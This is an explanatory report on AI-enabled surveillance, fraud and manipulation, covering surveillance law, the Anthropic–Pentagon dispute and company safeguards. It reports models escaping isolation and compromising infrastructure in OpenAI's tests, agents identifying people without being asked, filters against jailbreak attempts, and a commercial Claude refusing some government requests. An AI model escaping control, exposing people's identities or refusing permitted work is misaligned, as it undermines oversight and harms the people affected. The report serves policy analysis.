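Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 constructed cases with an innocent task. Refusals therefore offer limited protection. Wen and Li found that instructing models to respect privacy cut successful identifications from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it in its searches. Whoever runs the agent may be able to read those searches.

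### Asking questions about video

Face recognition, which predates language models, links pictures to names. It compares a face with those in a database and reports a match if two are similar enough. It works better on a clear passport photograph than on a blurred face at the back of a crowd. If operators accept weaker matches, they find more of the people they are looking for but also misidentify more strangers.

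Newer AI systems let people search video by describing what they want to see. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report on the change. Older systems offered a few dozen preset searches. With the new ones, an intelligence officer can search for two men handing over a bag, someone who changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted car. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities called it "the holy grail of surveillance".

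An official's enthusiasm for the system is evidence that it is used, but not that it is accurate. The behaviours the officer described can also have ordinary explanations. People hand each other bags all day, and someone who changes clothes three times may be going to the gym. Searching for these behaviours would therefore cast false suspicion on many people, even if the model never misread the video.

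### Why a search for rare people mostly finds the wrong ones

Suppose a security ministry is looking for 100 violent plotters in a population of 10 million. Its AI system correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. Then

plotters flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent people flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1% of the people the system flags are plotters, even though it is rarely wrong about any one person. This is the base-rate problem. When the target of a search is very rare, a small error rate applied to everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct identifications.

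Whether the ministry notices that nearly all of the 10,000 people are innocent depends on the last stage, acting. It will soon notice if officers have to visit them all, but it may never find out if the system just blocks their bank cards.

Base rates protect people much less when the target is common. Suppose the ministry wants to know which 50,000 people attended a demonstration. A system with the same error rates would flag 49,500 of them and about 9,950 others, so 83% of the people on its list would have attended. A system that is nearly useless for finding terrorists is therefore good enough for listing protesters, especially if the government is willing to punish some people who stayed at home.

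### When a second check helps

The usual way to deal with the base-rate problem is to check the flagged people again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 98 of the 99 plotters but only 10 of the 10,000 innocent people (0.1%).

| | Plotters | Innocent people | Plotters' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
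| After one check | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| After a second, independent check | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| If the second check repeats half the false alarms | 98 | About 5,000 | 2% |

If human agents spent two hours checking each of 10,000 people, the work would take 20,000 hours and cost $1 million at $50 an hour. At the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid for each AI investigation, it would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The lower cost could help innocent people, because a ministry that would have acted on the first list might now clear most of them. But it could also make mass searches worthwhile that would otherwise have produced more false alarms than the ministry could handle.

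The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the checks being independent. Two checks are likely to make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. For example, both may flag a cleaner as an accomplice because the cleaner's phone spends every night in the same office building as a suspect's. A second model can also share the first one's mistaken assumptions about what accomplices do.

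Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially when the models are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. In the personality study, the two models' judgements correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, far more closely than with what people said about themselves.

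None of these studies tested a surveillance system, so they don't show how many of the 10,000 false alarms a second model would repeat. But if it repeated just 1% of them, the innocent people left on the list would outnumber the plotters. Checking different evidence should work better than having a second model review the same records. For example, one phone call to the cleaner's employer could settle the matter, though a secretive ministry may not want to make it.

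Lermen and colleagues calculated how the base-rate problem would affect their system. They estimated that even if only one in 10,000 pseudonymous accounts had a match in the database, the system could still identify about 9% of those that did, and 90% of the names it produced would be correct. That requires the system to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to establish a rate that low. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, the test would probably have shown no errors, yet more than 90% of the names produced in their scenario would be wrong.

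### Whether people censor themselves

Surveillance can affect people whom no system flags. Schneier writes that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, which lawyers call a chilling effect, and he expects spying to make this worse. The effect is plausible, but Schneier offers no measurement of its size.

It is hard to measure how often people hold back because they fear being watched. Researchers can ask, but people may misjudge their own reasons or keep quiet about them. Researchers can also look for a change in behaviour after the public learns of a surveillance programme. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney documented the best-known example, a fall in visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. This is better evidence than a survey because it records what people did.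 But interest in a subject can fall for other reasons, and what people read may be a poor guide to whether they would join a strike or criticise a minister.

This evidence also predates modern AI, so it can't show how much AI adds. The effect of AI could be large, because many people have relied on the assumption that nobody would bother to read their messages. But self-censorship depends on what people believe about surveillance rather than on what it can do. People won't censor themselves because of a secret system until they hear of it, even if it reads everything, and a camera that doesn't work may still keep them away from a demonstration.

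False alarms could strengthen the chilling effect of surveillance. If people know that a system flags only those who plan violence, everyone else has little reason to change their behaviour. If it also flags people for handing over a bag or having the wrong phone nearby, and nobody outside the ministry knows what else looks suspicious, people can stay safe only by avoiding anything that might.

Academic peer review may be one of the first places where a chilling effect can be measured. Reviewers write anonymously so that they can criticise powerful colleagues, but Desai et al. have shown that a public model can name many of them. If reviews by well-known researchers become milder while those by unknown researchers don't, that would be fairly good evidence of a chilling effect, though reviewers' growing use of AI to write their reviews would make the comparison harder.

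## Who uses AI surveillance and what the law allows

Democracies and dictatorships buy many of the same surveillance tools, and officials in both say they need them to catch criminals and stop terrorists. Outsiders often learn which tools a government has bought long before they learn how it uses them.

### Documented use in four places

Some of the most detailed evidence from China concerns Xinjiang, a region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, Human Rights Watch published its analysis of a phone app that police there used to exchange information with a central data platform. The app's code showed that officers had to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity or avoided using their front door. This confirms what the authorities treated as suspicious, but not how the central platform chose whom to flag, so we can only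 infer how much of this AI did.

In November 2022, some Chinese people who had covered their faces while protesting against Covid restrictions got calls or visits from the police within days. The police didn't say how they had found them, but they could have used phone location records or face recognition. Since June 2025, China's privacy rules have generally required companies that use face recognition to offer people another way to prove who they are. But the rules also allow cameras in public places for public security, and the state decides what public security requires.

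Brazilian police use face recognition mainly to find fugitives. At the 2019 Carnival in Salvador, cameras led police to a man wanted for murder who had come dressed as a woman. São Paulo now has tens of thousands of cameras and publishes a running count of the arrests it credits to them. A Brazilian network of security researchers found that, among people arrested through face recognition in 2019 whose race was known, about 90% were Black, compared with a little over half of the population. Camera errors may have contributed, but so may inequality in who was on the wanted lists. Brazil's data protection law exempts public security, so it gives little help to people the police stop by mistake.

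In March 2025, the parliament of Hungary, an EU member state, passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Around 100,000 people or more marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't penalise them. It isn't publicly known whether the police used face recognition on the marchers.

In the United States, some of the best-documented cases involve purchased data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes a 2020 news report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The Pentagon admits it buys commercial data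 but hasn't revealed how much.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Just Security warns of what language models could do with the purchased data, but it documents no case of the Pentagon using them this way, so such use is still an inference.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act has prohibited several kinds of surveillance since 2 February 2025. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. Nobody may use AI to infer people's political opinions, religion or race from their faces or other biometric data, and employers and schools may not use it to read emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules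 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start using it without approval but must request approval within 24 hours.

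The Act does not prohibit searching recorded footage later, but treats it as a "high-risk" use that requires safeguards. So police in an EU country generally couldn't legally identify the woman at the edge of the demonstration as she stood there, but they might be able to identify her from a recording the following week if they were investigating a crime. The line between "live" and "later" therefore matters a great deal, and critics of the Hungarian law argued that fast checks of still pictures amounted to live recognition. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses like this one until as late as December 2027.

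The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore do things that the Act forbids the police to do, unless national law stops it.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI. Its main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which generally requires the government to get a warrant from a judge before it searches someone's private affairs. Courts traditionally held that the amendment didn't cover records people had given to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location history, ruling that even seven days of it was revealing enough to require a warrant. The court extended this to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), because even a brief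 record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

US agencies argue that these rulings apply only when an agency forces a company to hand over data. The police need a warrant to get a phone company's record of who was near a demonstration, but by the government's account an agency doesn't need one to buy similar information from a broker who collected it through weather and game apps. Critics call this the data-broker loophole. A 2022 report from the Director of National Intelligence described intelligence agencies' use of such data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. The loophole predates language models, but AI now makes the data much cheaper to analyse.

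The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have stopped agencies from buying some kinds of data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. Under their own 2024 framework, agencies decide for themselves whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of information about Americans and which safeguards it needs. On 5 June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires respect for civil liberties but, as Just Security points out, doesn't explain how agencies should ensure it.

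### Searching messages collected from foreigners

Critics see a similar gap in foreign-intelligence surveillance. Under a law known as Section 702, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects the communications of targeted foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. When an American writes to one of them, the NSA may collect that message too. If each target corresponded with three different Americans, the collected data would include messages from about a million Americans. Nobody outside the government knows the true number, because the NSA has refused to estimate it.

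The FBI has run millions of searches for information about Americans in databases containing this material. The court that supervises the programme found that the bureau's violations of the search rules were "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the programme kept running under approvals the court had already given.

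An older presidential order, Executive Order 12333, lets agencies collect communications abroad in bulk, without choosing targets and without court supervision. In one programme under the order, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

The rules for handling this data are designed for searches by people. An analyst who types in an American's name triggers restrictions and leaves a record. But if the analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, it can return an American's name that nobody typed. Intelligence reports replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", and a model may be able to identify the person without anyone filing a request. Agencies must normally delete Americans' information after five years unless an official finds that it has intelligence value, and a model could draft such justifications in very large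 numbers.

Just Security makes a convincing case that these safeguards could fail, but there is little public evidence on whether they have failed. Any analysis of AI by the supervising court is classified.

### The case for surveillance powers

Governments can point to arrests that surveillance has helped them make. London's Metropolitan Police credits live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces, whereas the security ministry in the earlier example wrongly flagged one person in 1,000. At London's rate, officers can check every alert by talking to the person flagged. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is a reason to investigate bias, though ten cases are too few to show how large any bias is.

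Ordinary cameras also seem to reduce crime a little. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of research, found that crime fell about 13% more in areas with cameras than in comparable areas without them. The benefit was clearest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

American officials cite Section 702 as useful against terrorism and espionage, and have said that it contributes to about 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is good evidence that the programme is useful for watching foreigners. Critics mainly object to the FBI searching the results for information about Americans without a warrant, and the figure is much weaker evidence that the FBI needs to do this.

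Supporters of data purchases argue that it would be odd to forbid an American agency to buy what an advertiser or a foreign government can buy. Critics reply that an advertiser, unlike the government, can't arrest people or put them on a watchlist.

Governments also argue that voters choose who sets these limits. Legislators can weigh a murder victim's interests against a passer-by's privacy, and voters can replace them if they get it wrong, whereas the managers of an AI company are unelected. If companies could decide which lawful operations a government may carry out, they would have power over public policy. Many of their supporters would object if a different company used that power to refuse help with border control, for example, or with enforcing environmental law.

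This argument depends on the public knowing roughly what its government is doing and on officials obeying the law. Civil-liberties groups counter with the example of the Vietnam war, when the US Army had some 1,500 agents watching civil rights groups and anti-war protesters and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. AI would let a much smaller staff keep far more files. Voters can't easily object to a secret programme, and each new government inherits the previous one's surveillance tools.

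### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over who sets the limits. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let them use Claude in ways that ordinary customers couldn't, such as to analyse foreign intelligence, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

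In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

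In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He argued that where mass domestic surveillance was legal, it was only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. For example, the government could buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could turn these into a full picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the restriction would have done little to protect people outside the United States. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

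Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to do what Anthropic feared, saying it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, DW reported. He called the Pentagon's request to Anthropic "simple" and "common-sense" and said the Pentagon wouldn't let any company dictate terms on its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

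Both sides could have been sincere, because they seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. The Pentagon's definition excludes buying commercial data about Americans and collecting their messages while targeting foreigners. Amodei had such purchases in mind, so a promise to obey the law didn't address his main worry.

Even if the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance, accepting the restriction would require someone to decide in each case whether an operation violated it. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander has good reason not to want to phone a supplier during an attack. This objection seems stronger for weapons than for mass surveillance, which agencies usually plan well in advance.

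On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Congress created such designations to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Amodei said that no American company had ever received one.

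### OpenAI's contract

The next day, OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon. It allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that this wording didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to their agreement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had been trying to calm the dispute but that the original deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

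The new clauses address purchased data more directly than the general promise to obey the law, but critics have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that these words could greatly weaken the protection. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental. If an analyst asks a model to study a foreign group and it also profiles 5,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it hadn't intended to profile them.

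OpenAI says it can check that the Pentagon keeps to the agreement, because the models run in the cloud with OpenAI's own safety systems and some of its staff have security clearance. Anthropic had nothing similar. Checking may still be difficult, because a request to summarise one person's movements looks much the same whether the data was obtained with a warrant or bought from a broker. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether either had happened.

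### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, Hegseth had used two separate laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Judge blocked the designation, 26 March | Court refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
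| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

In California, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and hadn't given the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo claiming that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed the evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

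Lin thought officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Within weeks, the government was discussing how to use Mythos Preview. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

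At the appeals court in Washington, however, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation.

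Katsas's concern applies even without remote access, because a company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks, and the model would still refuse them on a classified network. There was a minor precedent in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody showed that Anthropic had meant any harm. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government hadn't explained why these tests wouldn't reveal such a problem. Much of the disagreement between the courts is about how far judges should defer to the government on national security when its evidence is thin.

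Anthropic argued at a hearing in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, the company warns that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Supporters who filed briefs include 149 former judges, technology trade associations, a group of Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

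The full court hadn't announced a decision on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

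The lawsuits are about how the government treated Anthropic, so they probably won't settle what counts as mass domestic surveillance. Nothing in the dispute shows that anyone used Claude for it. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of any such surveillance the Pentagon may do, but eight other companies have since agreed to "lawful operational use".

### Whether surveillance keeps autocrats in power

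The best-known study of AI surveillance and protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local government tended to buy more face-recognition technology.

It is harder to show that the technology then reduced protest, because the places that buy it differ from those that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. Where local governments had already bought more face recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less additional unrest. The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more software, including for private customers.

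This is fairly good evidence that face recognition helps Chinese officials suppress protest. But the count of unrest comes from news reports. If officials who buy more cameras also get better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent effect would come from protests going unreported. Police who buy cameras may also hire more officers, and a comparison based on the weather can't separate the effects of the two.

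Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify his opponents has to keep everyone fairly content, perhaps with better schools and clinics. Once he can identify the few who might organise a revolt, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If Xu is right, surveillance can lead to worse public services even for people who never think of protesting.

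Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright compared dictatorships around the world in *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Of 91 that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average, and dictatorships that relied on it faced fewer protests. However, their measure of digital repression includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. Rich, well-organised regimes can also afford more technology and might have survived without it.

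All three studies use data from before modern language models, so they can't show what happens when a government can read everyone's messages as well as recognise their faces. Surveillance also doesn't always deter protest. Lawmakers threatened to identify everyone who came to the Budapest march, and it became one of the largest Pride marches in Hungary's history. Hungarians had less to fear than people in Xinjiang, since the threatened penalty was a fine.

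## Who can limit each harm

Almost everyone who can limit fraud and hacking wants less of both, because these crimes lose banks customers, damage AI companies' reputations and leave police forces facing angry victims. But the company that could limit manipulation may be the one exerting the influence, and the government that writes the rules on surveillance may also be its main user. Safeguards that work well against criminals may therefore do nothing to limit manipulation by a platform or surveillance by a government.

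### What AI companies can do about crime

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and each answer. SC Media reports that when activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement, which can end in a ban.

Some of the best measurements of such checks come from research on chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a model with and without separate filters on requests and answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Filters probably work less well against hacking and fraud, because security staff and thieves often ask for the same thing. Still, the forum users Hughes and colleagues studied complained about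 refusals, so refusals seem to be at least a nuisance to criminals.

Account bans are harder to evaluate, because a closed account doesn't tell us whether its owner gave up.

Companies can also restrict who can use their most capable models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the number of serious flaws publicly recorded in those organisations' software then rose steeply. This suggests defenders used their early access to find flaws, but that advantage lasts only the few months until open-weight models catch up.

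A restricted model can still do damage before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also asks governments there to require developers, hosts, deployers and users of AI to secure the systems they control. Companies rarely ask for rules on themselves, so this request is some evidence that their interests and the public's overlap on this issue.

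### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't ban anyone from using it, but it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

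The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, about a sixth less than the 57.5 points it would have risen without the filtering. The filtering also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in a long attack that allows only one try at each step. But the model Moonshot released still did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

Filtering training data seems to work better when the dangerous knowledge is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. This left the models with much less knowledge of the subject but no worse at unrelated tasks, and they withstood substantial efforts to restore the knowledge. Hacking, by contrast, draws on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Fraud would be even harder to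 filter out, since much of it takes only fluent, friendly writing.

### Stopping the money

Banks can act against fraud when criminals move the money, which is often the slowest step. They can do this without knowing whether a chatbot wrote the scam messages.

British banks check whether the name on an account matches the one the customer typed. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. They may also hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. The trade body UK Finance reports that losses to bank-transfer fraud fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024. Over the same period, the losses Americans reported to the FBI more than doubled.

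The comparison is only suggestive, because the American figures cover many more kinds of crime than the British ones, most of the fall in British losses came before refunds became compulsory, and those losses rose again in the first half of 2025.

The evidence that speed helps is better. In 2023, the FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,008 cases, and banks held $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71%. The bureau takes cases where it still has a chance of catching the money, so most victims shouldn't expect to do as well.

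A delay can also protect people who don't yet believe they are victims. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict the bank account of someone they think is about to pay a scammer, even if that person denies being scammed. This could protect someone who has spent months texting a fake romantic partner, but it also lets the police overrule adults' decisions about their own savings.

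Some companies make money from fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. A platform may lose money by removing a scam advert, whereas a bank that has to refund victims saves money by stopping the fraud. Also in November 2025, EU negotiators agreed in principle that platforms that leave a fraudulent advert up after someone reports it should have to repay banks.

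### When the persuader owns the channel

AI companies also have good reason to act against covert political accounts, because these accounts embarrass them. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. These measures apply to customers, so they don't address any political slant in ChatGPT itself.

Labels are a popular remedy, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. But a label may not make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, telling some that an AI had written them, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. The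 labels made no significant difference, even though about 95% of people who saw one believed it.

A label may help more with a fake video, where it tells viewers that the event may never have happened, but platforms have to show it. When the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a notice in the video's description.

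Governments can limit some kinds of personalisation. Since October 2025, EU law has tightly restricted the use of personal data to target political adverts online. Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political adverts in the EU. Their withdrawal removes one route for tailored manipulation, but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters. The law doesn't cover what an AI assistant tells someone who asks about a candidate.

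A company that slants its own assistant is the hardest to restrain. Outsiders can question the assistant and compare its answers with its rivals' answers, but they can't see why it answers as it does. After an unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025, xAI began publishing the assistant's instructions. Two months later, after Grok praised Hitler, outsiders could see that xAI had deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims. Publishing instructions makes a crude edit easier to catch, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training.

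Companies can also test their models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns participants to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without those instructions, or no AI at all, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. These tests show what a model could do for a manipulator. An independent tester would have to run similar tests on the finished product to find out whether the company itself was steering people.

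### When the state is the customer

A government can limit its own surveillance, and the laws described earlier show that governments sometimes do. Other people can make surveillance harder by controlling the data or the tools.

A company can't hand over data it doesn't hold. In December 2023, Google announced that it would move users' location histories from its servers to their phones. Google had been searching those histories to answer "geofence" warrants, which demand a list of everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time. After the move, it could no longer do this. This is strong evidence that limiting the data a company holds works, because the protection doesn't depend on how an official interprets the law. But the protection covers only one company's records, and an agency may still be able to buy similar data from a broker.

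Limiting how long agencies can keep records also restricts surveillance. An agency that deletes records after 30 days has about a sixtieth as much to search as one that keeps them for five years. If the government changes, the agency can't look up what someone did years earlier.

Citizens can sometimes limit surveillance by suing. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from billions of pictures it had collected online, and civil-liberties groups sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private companies across the United States, and to stop selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The settlement restricted government buyers only in Illinois, where the legislature had already passed a strong law, so police in other states could still buy access.

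AI companies can also refuse to help, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a refusal has little effect if other suppliers are as good.

### What the safety frameworks leave out

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI has a voluntary framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (last revised in April 2025), and a separate one to comply with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also has one of each, the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Frontier Compliance Framework* (published in December 2025). Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

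The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the AI Act, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

| Framework | Hacking | Manipulation | Surveillance |
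| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, voluntary | Tracked | Removed in April 2025 | Not listed |
| OpenAI, legal | Three tiers | Listed, without tiers | Not listed |
| Anthropic, voluntary | No threshold; references removed in February 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, legal | Covered | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google | One critical level | One exploratory level, added in September 2025 | Not listed |
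| EU code | Always assessed | Always assessed | Could count as a risk to fundamental rights |

From 2023, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four main risks. In August 2024, it was the only one of the four on which the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" rather than "low". OpenAI later removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle it through rules on how its models behave, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

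OpenAI's legal framework lists manipulation as a risk again, but the company calls its approach "exploratory" and hasn't set any tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. The argument is good for influence operations, because a test can't show who will open an account or what they will do with it. It is weaker for open-weight models, including those OpenAI released in 2025, because their developers can't monitor how they are used. The monitoring would also cover only OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI's own conduct.

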